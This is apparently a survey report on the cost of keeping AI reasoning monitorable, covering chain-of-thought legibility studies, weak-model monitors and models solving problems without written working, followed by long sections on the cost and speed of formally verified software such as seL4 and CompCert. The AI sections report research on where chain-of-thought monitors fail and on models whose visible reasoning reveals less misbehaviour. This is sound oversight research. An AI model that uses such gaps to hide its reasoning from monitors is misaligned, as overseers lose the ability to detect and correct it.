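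The researchers first trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to write shorter reasoning. A language model rated the reasoning on a 0-to-4 scale developed by Emmons and colleagues. The scale combines legibility with coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the output. On graduate-level science questions, the average rating fell from 3.79 to 3.48. Training for informative reasoning then recovered 56.3% of that loss, bringing the rating to about 3.66, and kept 80.2% of the reduction in length.

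The benefit was smaller on tests further from the training questions. The model recovered 42.4% of the loss on MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, and 23.6% on AIME. Anwar and colleagues report that its task performance held steady or improved on both.

The main drawback was longer text. When the researchers applied the same method to the model before it had learned to be brief, its reasoning grew from an average of 71 sentences to 115 under the looser of two settings. If computation rises in proportion to the number of sentences, that is about 62% more computation. The share of reasoning chains with at least one passage that measurably affected the final answer rose only from 41.9% to 45.5%, which is within the margin of error.

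Developers may be able to shorten a model's reasoning moderately without losing much of the information it gives about the model's answers. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) compares several ways of shortening it. The shorter reasoning was generally less useful for predicting the model's answers to related questions, but it mostly still revealed when something had influenced an answer. Where it became less revealing, the size of the loss depended more on how much training had shortened the reasoning than on its final length.

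### Can a weaker model use the reasoning?

A weak model may be unable to follow text that a capable judge rates highly. Roytburg and colleagues had two weak models, Phi-3-Mini (3.8 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-1B, finish problems from the opening of a strong model's reasoning. They repeated the test with progressively longer openings, using only problems that all the strong models had solved.

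The main score, transfer utility, is the weak model's average accuracy over all the openings. If it fails after seeing 25% and 50% of the reasoning but succeeds after 75% and 100%, the score is 0.5. Reasoning that stated the answer in its first line could score 1 without explaining anything. The researchers therefore ranked the models again using only openings that ended before the answer first appeared, and the order stayed broadly the same (average correlation 0.84).

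Comparing models from the same family removes some of the differences that complicate the overall link between higher accuracy and lower transfer utility. The study includes two models each from the GPT-OSS, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. In all three pairs, the more accurate model ranked lower on transfer utility, though only by one or two places out of 12.

Longer reasoning was generally more useful to the weak models (correlation 0.68). Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 had high accuracy and high transfer utility, but their reasoning was long and often repetitive. Roytburg and colleagues did not test human readers, and people checking solutions in 45 seconds, as in OpenAI's prover-verifier study, might well prefer shorter text.

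Transfer utility also helped predict whether a weak monitor could spot wrong answers. This table shows results for four models. The last column gives Phi-3-Mini's F1 score for spotting the models' own mistakes in competition mathematics. F1 combines the share of wrong solutions that the monitor flags with the share of its flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

| Model | Accuracy | Transfer-utility rank | Monitor's F1 |
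|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11th | 0.470 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9th | 0.630 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1st | 0.804 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3rd | 0.846 |

On graduate-level science questions, the link disappeared once the researchers accounted for length. They suggest that a small monitor can check a step of algebra on the page but can't work out a scientific fact it lacks.

Newer models show a similar pattern. In *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026), researchers gave reasoning from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to other models. Strong models reached nearly the same accuracy as Astra, while weaker ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5 benefited less. The strongest models wrote the most compressed reasoning, and the researchers predict that filling in the missing steps would make it much more useful to weaker models, restoring most of its value. If they are right, much of the legibility is lost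 because the reasoning is too short, and developers could recover it by paying for longer outputs.

### When the work happens outside the text

More text helps only if it reflects how the model reached its answer. In October 2025, Emmons and colleagues found that several frontier models still scored high on both legibility and coverage. Since then, models have become much better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning.

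*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before release, reports that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected. For example, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without any written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to a Chinese news report on the tests, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Earlier models had managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes.

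This ability seems to come partly from ordinary progress. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links it to lower perplexity, meaning better text prediction after initial training. Some changes to a model's architecture also contribute. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link with perplexity. Better prediction makes models more capable, so developers are unlikely to give it up for readable reasoning. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports that the model's chain of thought contains less evidence of misbehaviour than those of earlier models.

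A monitor can miss what influenced a model's answer even when the model needs its written reasoning to reach that answer. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) demonstrates such failures in four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families. So even if hard problems force a model to write out its reasoning, this offers less protection than it first appears to.

A low legibility tax can be misleading. If a model has already solved a problem internally, asking it for a readable explanation adds a little text without reducing accuracy, but the explanation may reveal little about how the model found the answer. Requiring the model to work through the problem in the text could carry a higher tax as models improve, because they could otherwise reach the same answer while writing almost nothing. Measuring the tax is therefore of little use without also measuring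 how much the readable reasoning reveals to a monitor.

Hidden reasoning is less of a problem when checking an answer, because valid steps establish the answer even if a separate model wrote them. It matters more when the goal is to learn why a model acted as it did, or when the answer has no justification that a checker can test independently.

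## How much extra work does it take to prove software correct?

Most evidence on the burden of formal verification concerns labour, which is a development tax. The best-documented case is the seL4 kernel. Its developers spent about 2.2 person-years writing it and about 20 proving it correct, though nearly half of the proof work went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. Published estimates of how much verification multiplied the work range from a factor of 2 to a factor of 25, mainly because they count different things.

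### Where the work went

The seL4 team described the kernel at three levels of detail. The abstract specification defines what each operation must achieve. When the kernel chooses which program to run next, for example, this specification only requires it to pick one that is ready, or to idle. The executable specification defines the method of choosing, which is to search a set of queues from the highest priority down. The developers wrote it as a working prototype in the programming language Haskell, and a translator converted it for use in the proof assistant Isabelle. The most detailed level is the C code that runs on real hardware.

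Two proofs connect these levels. The design proof shows that the executable specification does only what the abstract one permits, and the code proof shows that the C code does only what the executable specification permits. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein and colleagues, 2014) breaks down the labour. The line counts below come from their earlier paper on the kernel.

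| Work | Person-years | Lines |
|---|---|---|
| Haskell prototype, including design and testing | 2.0 | 5,700 |
| C code | 0.2 | 8,700 |
| Preparing the two specifications in Isabelle | 0.5 | 4,900 (abstract), 13,000 (executable) |
| Design proof | 8 | 110,000 |
| Code proof | 3 | 55,000 |
| Reusable tools, libraries and frameworks | 9 | About 35,000, including generated proofs |
| Total | 22.7 | |

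About 80% of the effort on the design proof, or roughly 6.4 person-years, went into invariants, which are conditions that must hold before and after every kernel operation. The executable specification alone has about 80 of them. For example, the kernel keeps programs that are ready to run in linked lists, where each entry points to its neighbours, and one invariant requires every backward pointer to lead to the right entry. Any code that writes to the kernel's memory could break a pointer, so the team had to prove that none of it does, including code unrelated to scheduling.

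### Reconciling the published figures

The proof covers about 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*. The rest is startup code. People wrote about 165,000 of the 200,000 lines of proof and a program generated the others, according to Microkerneldude. *Proof Statistics* incorrectly describes them all as manually written.

The proofs have also grown since 2009. They reached about 500,000 lines by 2015 and later passed 600,000, as the team proved security properties and supported new features and hardware. The original proof took 11 person-years and had 165,000 lines, or 15,000 lines per person-year. Some writers combine that effort with a later line count. *Designing Systems for Push-Button Verification* (Nelson, Sigurbjarnarson and Wang, 2017), for example, lists 480,000 lines of proof next to the 11 person-years, which would imply about 44,000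 lines per person-year.

The usual totals for labour are 20 and 25 person-years. The lower total covers only the proof work, including tools. NICTA (2009), the Australian research institute where the team worked, lists 12 person-years for verifying the kernel, 10 for frameworks, 2 for the Haskell design and a few months for the C code. These add up to just over 24, which NICTA gives as 25. Klein explains in *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* that the 25 also includes exploratory work and models that the team never used in the final proof. The kernel's own proof accounts for 11 or 12 person-years in every version.

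By 2014 the team had spent another 8.5 person-years on later proofs, which covered security properties, the compiled code, a faster way of passing messages and a language for describing which programs may access what. Including these proofs brings the total to about 31 person-years.

To turn any of these totals into a multiplier, one also needs an estimate for an unverified kernel. There are three candidates:

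- **seL4's own code** took 2.2 person-years to design, write and test.
- **SLOCCount**, a program that estimates development effort from line counts, gives 4 person-years for a kernel of seL4's size.
- **Pistachio**, an unverified kernel from the same family, took about 6 person-years.

| Effort counted for verified seL4 | Person-years | Multiple of own code | Multiple of SLOCCount estimate | Multiple of Pistachio |
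|---|---|---|---|---|
| All work, including tools | 22.7 | 10.3 | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| Code, specifications and kernel proof | 13.7 | 6.2 | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| Team's forecast for a similar new kernel | 8 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 1.3 |

Klein and colleagues (2014) conclude that verification takes about twice as much effort as ordinary development. They divide their forecast of 8 person-years for a second kernel, which nobody had yet built, by SLOCCount's estimate of 4. In *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues cite the same analysis for a factor of about five, probably because they count the work the team had already done.

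The figure of 25 has the weakest basis. It comes from a 2012 article that compared seL4 with a system built without verification, testing or quality assurance. Toby Murray (2015), a member of the seL4 team, suggested on the project's mailing list that the article had started from the 25-person-year total. He also recalled a rule of thumb that a simple kernel takes about one person-year. Dividing the first number by the second gives 25, but seL4 is very different from a simple kernel, and a comparison with untested software is weak evidence of how much extra work proof takes.

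A multiplier of about six is the most informative for seL4 itself, because it compares the same kernel with and without its proof and leaves out tools that later projects don't have to build again. But it probably overstates the extra work compared with an unverified kernel that people would trust in practice. Testing and student projects had found 16 bugs in the C code before the code proof began in earnest, and the proof then exposed another 144. In one of them, the hardware used 0xFF to signal that no interrupt was waiting, but one piece of code checked for zero. The developers of an unverified kernel would have to find such mistakes some other way or leave them for users to find. The 2.2 person-years include little of that work.

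However, these figures come from a project that succeeded. In the 1970s, researchers at UCLA spent five person-years on a secure version of Unix and finished 90% of the specification but only 20% of the proofs. Researchers on a later project, Verisoft XT, tried to verify Microsoft's Hyper-V, which runs several operating systems on one machine. They eventually gave up and demonstrated some of their techniques on a small, idealised substitute. A team attempting its first large proof should allow for the risk of not finishing as well as the multiplier.

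### Cost per line

Klein and colleagues (2014) put the cost of all 22.7 person-years at $362 per line of code, and expected a repeat to cost $127 per line. Klein had earlier estimated $700 per line for the full 25 person-years, or less than $350 for the 12 spent on the kernel's proof. The two totals cover similar amounts of labour, so most of the difference must come from the assumed price of labour. For 8,700 lines, $700 per line works out to about $244,000 per person-year, and $362 to about $139,000.

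Gernot Heiser, who led the research group behind seL4, gives a figure of less than $400 in *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a post on his blog microkerneldude. He says this excludes one-off spending on tools and libraries, but the 2014 analysis includes that spending in its $362. He also estimates that seL4 cost two to three times as much as Pistachio. That fits the multiple of 2.3 in the table above, which excludes the tools.

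Traditional high-assurance software is more expensive. Green Hills, a company that sells a high-assurance kernel, quoted about $1,000 per line for everything from design to certification. The same figure is an industry rule of thumb for level 6 of the Common Criteria, a seven-level international scheme for certifying computer security. The original seL4 paper gave the rule of thumb as $10,000 per line, which the team later corrected as a typing error.

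On these figures, seL4 cost a little over a third as much per line as conventional certified software and came with a stronger guarantee. Klein concedes that the comparison is not entirely fair, because certification involves more than verification and mostly concerns security, whereas the seL4 proof covers everything the kernel does. In *Mathematically Verified Software Kernels* (2014), Potts, Bourquin and colleagues add $78 per line for seL4's security proofs and still find it much cheaper than certification. Their employers, NICTA and General Dynamics, both had an interest in the result. General Dynamics was building products on such kernels.

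The saving applies only to developers who would otherwise pay for certification. Most software doesn't have to be certified, so proving it correct is an extra cost for its developers.

### Why proof-to-code ratios mislead

Other verified systems appear to have needed much less proof. The table gives sizes from microkerneldude, in thousands of lines. CertiKOS is another operating-system kernel, SeKVM runs virtual machines, and Ironclad is a set of secure applications with the system software beneath them. The final column divides the proof size by the square of the specification size.

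| System | Type of proving | Code | Specification | Proof | Proof ÷ code | Proof ÷ specification² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | Interactive | 8.5 | 4.9 | 165 | 19 | 6.9 |
| CertiKOS | Interactive | 6.5 | 1.4 | 95 | 15 | 48 |
| SeKVM | Interactive | 3.8 | 1.7 | 24 | 6.4 | 8.3 |
| Ironclad | Automated | 7.0 | 3.5 | 33 | 4.8 | 2.7 |
| CompCert (share of text) | Interactive | 24%, including semantics | 21%, lemma statements and supporting definitions | 44% | – | – |

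The table's entry for CompCert, a verified C compiler, comes from *Mining the Archive of Formal Proofs* by Blanchette, Haslbeck and colleagues, which gives shares of the text instead of line counts. The paper groups the compiler's code with its semantics, the formal account of what programs mean, so the table can't separate code from specification as it does for other entries. CompCert is also written in the proof assistant's own language, so a line of its code is not equivalent to a line of C.

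Heiser wrote the 2025 post after seeing a research paper that compared systems only by their ratio of proof to code, which made newer systems look three or four times as efficient as seL4. The ratio doesn't measure how much each team proved. As in the sorting example, a fuller specification lengthens the proof without changing the code, so a project can lower its ratio by proving less.

Heiser also objects that a ratio is a fair comparison only when its two quantities grow in proportion. Proof grows faster than specification, so a large system has a worse ratio than a small one even if both teams work equally efficiently. If proof grows with the square of the specification, the last column is a fairer comparison. SeKVM needed a third as much proof per line of code as seL4, but slightly more by the squared measure.

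Heiser has a stake in this argument, because it makes the seL4 project look better. The length of a specification is also an imperfect measure of how much it demands, since a team could write the same requirements in twice as many lines. CertiKOS's high score doesn't necessarily mean its team worked inefficiently, because its proof deals with concurrency (several computations running at once), which the seL4 team avoided by verifying a single-processor version. Still, the sorting example is enough to establish Heiser's criticism of the simple ratio, whether or not seL4 comes out ahead.

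### Does proof grow with the square of the specification?

*Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification* (Matichuk, Murray and colleagues, 2015) found that, within each project, the size of a proof rose with the square of the size of the statement being proved. The study covered 15,018 lemmas, the smaller results that make up a long proof, with about 215,000 lines of proof between them. Most of the lemmas came from seL4. Statement size was the number of distinct definitions a lemma's statement relies on, including definitions inside other definitions. Proof size was the number of lines needed to establish the lemma, including the proofs of any lemmas it uses.

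Invariants may explain why the work of proving a kernel correct grows faster than the kernel. Someone has to show that each operation preserves each invariant, so a kernel with 10 operations and 10 invariants needs 100 checks. Doubling both numbers raises that to 400.

Staples, Jeffery and colleagues (2014), in *Productivity for proof engineering*, found that labour rises in proportion to lines of proof. Together, the two results imply that doubling a specification roughly quadruples the work. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* draws the same inference but treats it as provisional, because the studies measured different things. Matichuk and colleagues compared individual lemmas within a project, and nobody had shown that the same relationship holds for whole-system specifications.

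The quadratic curve also fits some kinds of proof much better than others. Blanchette and colleagues repeated the analysis on the Archive of Formal Proofs, a public collection of about 200 Isabelle projects. Roughly half fitted it poorly or had too few lemmas to test, and about 50 fitted it well. Software verification projects were among the best fits, but the multiplier on the squared term ranged from 0.07 to 21.29, so the curve from one project can't predict the cost of another.

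Even a good fit doesn't mean that doubling the specification always quadruples the proof. For JinjaThreads, a large Isabelle project on a dialect of Java, Blanchette and colleagues' curve is

lines of proof = 0.12x² + 16.48x + 283.49

where x is the size of the statement. Going from x = 100 to x = 200 raises the predicted proof from about 3,100 lines to 8,400, a factor of 2.7. Going from 300 to 600 raises it from about 16,000 to 53,400, a factor of 3.3. The squared term dominates only when statements are large.

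This curve also depends on an adjustment that ignores any definition a lemma's statement mentions but its proof never uses. For JinjaThreads, statement size explains 71% of the variation in proof size with this adjustment, but only 35% without it. Someone estimating the work in advance would have to guess which definitions the proof will use.

### Splitting a system into parts

If the square law holds, dividing a system into independent parts makes it much cheaper to verify. Let S be the size of the specification and let the cost be V = aS², where a is a constant. Split the system into k equal parts, each with a specification of size S/k. The cost of each part is

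a(S/k)² = V/k²

and the cost of all k parts is k × V/k² = V/k. If seL4's 11 person-years of proof followed this rule and the kernel split neatly into four, each quarter would take about 0.7 person-years, and the whole proof 2.75.

Heiser, who gives this calculation, calls it vastly oversimplified. Each part needs a specification of how it interacts with the others, and someone has to prove that the parts work correctly together. Suppose the interactions add i to the specification of each part. The total cost is then

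ka(S/k + i)² = a(S + ki)²/k

If describing the interactions doubles each part's specification (i = S/4), proving four parts separately takes a(2S)²/4 = aS², as much work as proving the undivided system. Proving that the parts fit together adds to that.

Two parts of a program are not independent if code in one can break an invariant in the other. In seL4, almost every part depends on almost every other. A microkernel contains only the functions that developers could not move out into ordinary programs, and those functions share memory and data structures. Heiser therefore doubts that modularity would greatly reduce the work of verifying a kernel like seL4. He adds that the systems said to be similar but simpler have all given up some generality or performance.

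Software that runs on a kernel is easier to divide, because a verified kernel can keep the parts separate. Klein describes a device that connects one terminal to either of two secret networks and must never let information pass between the networks. It runs several copies of Linux, each with about a million lines of code. Besides the kernel, seL4, only one program of about 2,000 lines has to behave correctly for the networks to stay separate. The copies of Linux don't need proofs because seL4 limits what they can reach. At Heiser's 2016 estimate for seL4 of 1.4 person-years per thousand lines, proving a million lines would take 1,400 person-years. Under the square law it would take well over 100,000.

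Klein had not yet proved every step of the argument for this device, but a later project tested the same approach on an unmanned Boeing helicopter. According to *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, professional attackers who started with full control of a Linux system on board could not break out of it to interfere with the helicopter's other systems. This isolation is a narrower guarantee than full correctness, because Linux can still crash or give wrong results.

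### Keeping a proof up to date

Proofs also add to the cost of every later change. The seL4 team re-runs all its proofs automatically after each change to the code, which identifies the parts that no longer hold. The time needed to repair them depends heavily on how many invariants the change affects. Klein and colleagues (2014) say they can't give a general figure, but describe several cases:

- **Small optimizations** took about one day to write and two or three to verify.
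- **A new system call** that combined several existing ones took a day to design and write, and about a week to verify.
- **Interrupts, page tables and separate address spaces**, which the team added together, took several person-months to write and 1.5 to 2 person-years to verify. That was 32% of the time the team had spent on verification until then. The change altered 12% of the Haskell code and added another 37%.
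- **Reply capabilities** affected less than 5% of the code but took about one person-year to verify, or 17% of the original proof effort.

Reply capabilities took so much work to verify because they broke assumptions throughout the kernel. A capability is a token that gives a program permission to do something. Many conditions must hold for the kernel to create or delete one safely, and it had previously done so only in carefully controlled places. A reply capability lets a program answer a message once, so the kernel has to create one whenever a message arrives and delete it after use. The team had to prove the conditions again for many new paths through the code, and some of the conditions turned out to be false. Relative to the amount of code, this change took at least five times as much work to verify as the much larger one before it.

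Verification reduces the effort of some later work. The team doesn't have to fix implementation bugs in verified code, which are a common reason to change ordinary software. Knowing the invariants helped the team shorten one optimization from about 20 lines to one. Once the code provably matches the abstract specification, researchers can prove many further properties on the specification alone. Proving that programs can't change data without permission took 7.4 person-months, about a tenth of what the team thinks it would have taken directly on the code.

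Proving confidentiality, meaning that programs can't obtain information they aren't allowed to access, took 40.7 person-months. Nearly half of that effort went into removing choices the abstract specification had left open and then repairing the existing proofs.

### Did better tools reduce the cost?

Automated provers reduced the extra work of proof for simpler systems. The University of Washington's lecture notes on verification give Ironclad's effort as three person-years for 6,500 lines of code, or about 0.46 person-years per thousand lines, a third of Heiser's 1.4 for seL4. Proof sizes suggest a similar reduction, since Ironclad needed between a third and two-fifths as much proof as seL4 and SeKVM, allowing for the square law. Heiser suggests a fivefold reduction from curves drawn through a few systems, but doesn't claim that they are good predictors.

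The savings are less certain for complex systems. An automated prover has to cover every state a program could reach, and the number of states grows explosively with the program's complexity. Heiser (2023) says in *Verification and seL4* that automatic methods can check particular properties of large programs but can prove full correctness only in simple cases, such as the research kernel Hyperkernel. People also still have to supply invariants, which took more than half of the 11 person-years spent on seL4's proof, so automating only the remaining steps could not have halved the effort.

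The seL4 researchers designed a programming language, Cogent, to make verification easier. Its compiler translates a program into C and produces a specification of the program in Isabelle, with a proof that the C code matches it. This automates the equivalent of seL4's code proof, which took 3 of the 11 person-years. People still have to prove that the program does what its designers intended, and write and verify some basic data structures in C by hand.

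*COGENT* (Amani, Hixon and colleagues) tests the Cogent language by using it to write two Linux file systems. Heiser's 2016 post reports the effort of verifying two operations in one of them, BilbyFs. Writing pending changes to storage took 300 lines of Cogent and 5,700 lines of proof, and looking up a file's record took 200 lines of Cogent and 1,800 of proof. The work took 0.6 person-years per thousand lines, less than half of seL4's 1.4.

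The comparison shows that two file-system operations took less effort to verify than a kernel, but not all of the difference can be credited to Cogent. Heiser points out that BilbyFs was more modular than a microkernel can be, and that the figures cover only small pieces of code. If effort grows with the square of size, effort per line grows in proportion to size, so 500 lines should take much less effort per line than 8,700, whatever the language.

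Cogent also made the software less efficient. The file systems moved data about as fast as versions written directly in C, but used about twice as much processor time. One reason was that the generated code made unnecessary copies of data. Heiser expected a better compiler to fix this. Until it did, Cogent saved developers some of the extra work, but the software used more processor time whenever it ran.

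In 2014, Klein and colleagues were optimistic that more automation would soon halve the cost of verification again and make it competitive with ordinary development. In 2016, Heiser estimated that Cogent had already closed at least half of the cost gap, and was confident that the rest would be closed within a few years. By April 2025, Heiser no longer expected anyone to verify a system like seL4 at much lower cost soon, and thought automated provers had almost no chance of handling one.

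The 2016 forecast was therefore wrong for kernels, at least before language models began to write proofs. It may have been more accurate for modular software such as file systems, where Cogent could remove a larger share of the work. Heiser estimated that writing seL4 in Cogent would have saved between a third and half of the verification effort. But the language's restrictions would have forced much of the kernel into external libraries, which Heiser thought would defeat the point of using Cogent.

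## Is verified software slower, or able to do less?

Verified software can still be fast. Code compiled with CompCert, a verified C compiler, runs about 10–20% slower than optimized code from a leading conventional compiler on CompCert's own tests, and the verified seL4 kernel passes messages faster than two unverified kernels in an outside comparison. But developers often leave out optimizations, features or kinds of behaviour that would be hard to prove correct. The published figures come only from systems that people managed to verify, so they probably understate how much speed or capability ordinary software would lose if it were verified.

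### CompCert's speed

Most compilers can optimize a program, which means rewriting it so that it does the same thing in less time. GCC, a widely used free compiler, has several optimization levels, from 0 (almost none) to 3.

In the CompCert manual's comparison with GCC 11 on a 64-bit ARM processor, CompCert's code generally runs twice as fast as GCC's at optimization level 0 and about 10% slower than GCC's at level 1. Older figures on the CompCert website put its code at 10% slower than GCC 4's at level 1, 15% slower at level 2 and 20% slower at level 3. The gap is wider for programs that do a lot of matrix arithmetic.

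In Leike's terms, this is a performance tax of roughly 10–20%. Monniaux and Six (2021) report in *Simple, light, yet formally verified, global common subexpression elimination* that CompCert appeals to makers of safety-critical systems such as aircraft, but that its moderate level of optimization deters developers of less critical devices.

### One proof for each optimization

CompCert's main theorem is that any machine code the compiler produces without reporting an error behaves in a way the source program allows. The developers split the proof into 15 parts, one for each pass the compiler makes over a program. Anyone who adds an optimization must prove that it preserves the behaviour of every program in every possible run.

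Inlining is a simple example. The compiler replaces a call to a function with a copy of the function's body, which saves the time spent on the call. Monniaux and Six count about 560 lines of code and 2,100 lines of proof for this pass. The proof is long because merging two functions changes how the program lays out its memory. Developers may also have to repair such proofs whenever they change the compiler, add a processor or update the proof assistant.

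CompCert therefore has fewer optimizations than GCC. It doesn't yet optimize loops. The official version also leaves instructions in roughly the order of the source code, which is often not the fastest (Bonneau, Boulmé and colleagues, 2023, *Optimizations and security in the CompCert verified compiler*).

Monniaux and Six added one of the missing loop optimizations. Their example is a loop that repeatedly adds numbers to the same cell of a table. CompCert worked out the cell's address again on every pass through the loop, although the address never changed. The new version fixes this in two steps:

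1. It copies the first pass of the loop and places the copy in front of the loop.
2. It looks for calculations whose results are already available and reuses those results.

The first step makes the program calculate the address before the loop begins, so the second step can remove the calculation from the loop. Each step has its own fairly simple proof. The researchers also proved a small checker correct instead of the code that copies the loop. The checker compares each copied instruction with the original and rejects the result if they don't match, so a bug in the copying code can make a program slower but not incorrect.

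The table shows the extra processor cycles that the improved compiler's code needed compared with GCC's at level 2. The last column is an estimate of the average gap before the improvement, based on the researchers' figures for how many cycles the improvement saved.

| Processor | Average | Best program | Worst program | Average before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARM Cortex-A53 | +10% | −23% | +87% | about +31% |
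| Rocket (RISC-V) | +29% | 0% | +184% | about +43% |
| Intel Xeon | +21% | −3% | +189% | about +53% |
| Kalray KV3 | +8% | −13% | +88% | about +21% |

The gaps before the improvement are larger than the 15% on CompCert's website, probably because most of the test programs were short loops over arrays, where CompCert is weakest. The benefit depended heavily on the program. On the ARM processor, one matrix calculation needed about 61% more cycles than with GCC before the new optimization, which removed the whole gap. On picosat, which solves logic problems, the optimization saved only 1% and left a gap of about 38%.

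Much of the slowdown in this case came from one missing optimization, which the researchers added with about 4,200 lines of code and proof. An earlier, more general extension to CompCert achieved similar speeds on many of the same programs but took about 53,000 lines. So the work needed to verify an optimization depends partly on how it is designed.

CompCert lacks some optimizations for reasons other than proof. Tristan and Leroy proved a related loop optimization correct in 2009, but it never became part of CompCert, partly because it was too slow on large functions. GCC's lead may also reflect how much work people have put into it.

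seL4's developers avoid the slowdown from CompCert, a verified compiler, by compiling the kernel with GCC and verifying the output with an automatic tool. They tried CompCert years ago and the kernel became slower, according to a reply on the project's forum, *Compiling seL4 with CompCert*. CompCert's proof also uses a different logic from seL4's, so the two couldn't have been combined into one complete proof. Monniaux and Six note that nobody had applied the automatic tool to other programs, which suggests that it is limited or takes a lot of work to adapt.

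### How Airbus could gain speed from a verified compiler

Code from a verified compiler can run slower than code from GCC at optimization level 1 and still run faster than the code a safety-critical project uses today. Aviation rules require manufacturers to show that the machine code in a flight-control computer corresponds to its source code. Airbus couldn't inspect the inner workings of the compiler it bought, so it met this requirement by switching optimization off.

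Airbus builds the software from a library of about 145 small blocks, such as additions and filters. Without optimization, the compiler turns each block into one of a few fixed patterns of instructions. Engineers can test those patterns once and then confirm that the finished program contains only those patterns. An optimizing compiler would translate the same block differently depending on the surrounding code, so engineers would have to check far more code.

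The fixed patterns waste instructions. Adding two numbers takes four, because the program loads both numbers from memory, adds them and stores the result, even if the next block uses that result immediately. CompCert can often keep all three numbers in the processor, so the addition takes one instruction.

Bedin França, Favre-Felix and colleagues, in *Towards Optimizing Certified Compilation in Flight Control Software*, compiled about 2,500 files from a realistic prototype and calculated the worst-case execution time, an upper limit on how long the code could take to run. The last column below is worked out from their averages.

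| Compiler | Worst-case time compared with existing practice | Extra time compared with full optimization |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional, no optimization (existing practice) | – | about 23% |
| CompCert | −12.0% | about 8% |
| Conventional, full optimization | −18.4% | – |

CompCert produces faster code than existing practice does, but slower code than the fastest available. The second comparison is closer to the definition of the legibility tax. By that measure, Airbus's tax for keeping the compiler's output checkable was already about 23%. A machine-checked proof could have reduced it to about 8%, because the engineers would no longer have needed the output itself to be simple.

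A larger test gave a similar result. In *Formally verified optimizing compilation in ACG-based flight control software*, Bedin França, Blazy and colleagues (2012) compiled about 3,600 files, equivalent to a whole flight-control program. The worst-case time per task fell by an average of 10.6%. The slowest files improved by only 3.8%, mostly because they spent their time waiting for hardware.

Both studies were experiments at Airbus, and CompCert's lead developer was among the researchers. The researchers had not yet worked out how to satisfy the aviation rules with CompCert's proof instead of the fixed patterns, and Airbus couldn't use the extra speed unless they did. In *Formally verified compilation*, AbsInt, which sells CompCert, quotes a user whose processor load was about 28% lower with CompCert than with a conventional compiler.

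### seL4's speed

The seL4 developers treated speed as a requirement from the beginning. According to seL4's *Performance*, they aimed for a kernel at most 10% slower than the fastest kernels of the time. The project now claims seL4 is 2 to 10 times as fast as any other microkernel on key benchmarks.

The main benchmark is the time it takes to send a message between two programs. Services such as file storage run as separate programs on a microkernel, so a single user request can involve many messages. In *SkyBridge*, Mi, Li and colleagues (2019) timed a message and its reply on three microkernels running on the same Intel processor. They tested seL4, which they had no part in building, Fiasco.OC, which belongs to the same family of kernels, and Google's Zircon.

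| Kernel | Cycles, both programs on one core | Cycles, programs on different cores |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 986 | 6,764 |
| Fiasco.OC | 2,717 | 8,440 |
| Zircon | 8,157 | 20,099 |

On one core, seL4 was 2.8 times as fast as Fiasco.OC and 8.3 times as fast as Zircon, which fits the project's claim. seL4 is faster because it has a special route for short messages that skips the slow process of deciding which program runs next, whereas Zircon has no such route and copies each message twice. These reasons have little to do with proof, and a good unverified kernel could presumably use the same techniques. The results therefore show that verification didn't prevent seL4 from being fast, but not that it made seL4 faster.

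The researchers measured the other kernels mainly to test their own design, SkyBridge, which lets one program call another without going through the kernel. With SkyBridge, a message and its reply took 396 cycles on all three systems, about two-fifths of seL4's normal time, and a database running on seL4 handled 82% more work on average. If SkyBridge is the baseline, the verified kernel does carry a performance tax. But SkyBridge depends on a feature of Intel processors and adds 1,500 lines of privileged code beneath the kernel that users would have to trust.

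Comparisons between microkernels also leave out the slowdown from using a microkernel at all. Mi and colleagues built a small encrypted data store in three parts. When the parts shared one area of memory and called each other directly, an operation on very small entries took 2,707 cycles. When seL4 kept the parts separate and passed messages between them, the same operation took 7,929 cycles, or 193% more. For entries 64 times as large, the difference was 40%, because the program spent more of its time on useful work.

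People built microkernels long before anyone verified one, and separation makes a system more secure even if the kernel is unverified. But a proof on the scale of seL4's is feasible only because the kernel is so small. Verification therefore indirectly causes some of the time lost to passing messages, at least for developers who would otherwise have chosen a larger kernel.

### A faster verified replacement at Amazon

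Amazon's authorization engine is the clearest case of verified software outperforming the unverified software it replaced. The engine decides whether a user of Amazon's cloud service may carry out an action, such as reading a file, and it runs a billion times per second. Amazon spent four years building the verified version, which went into service in 2024 (Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*).

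The new engine is about three times as fast as the old one, and the average response time fell by 65%. The slowest requests improved even more. On four busy services, the time within which the engine answers 99% of requests fell by 83%.

The old engine had been in use for about a decade when the project began, and rewriting it brought some improvement before the team started optimizing. A new engine without a proof might have been just as fast. Measuring the tax as this field defines it would therefore require comparing the verified engine with an unverified one built with the same effort, not with the old engine.

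Proof could still plausibly make software faster. The old engine protected so many customers that the team found it increasingly hard to justify complicated changes, including optimizations. With the new engine, programmers can rewrite slow code and prove that the new version meets the same specification. They removed repeated calculations and unnecessary copying this way, and their tests never found a wrong decision caused by an optimization. Developers could in principle make the same optimizations in an unverified program, but they may consider the changes too risky.

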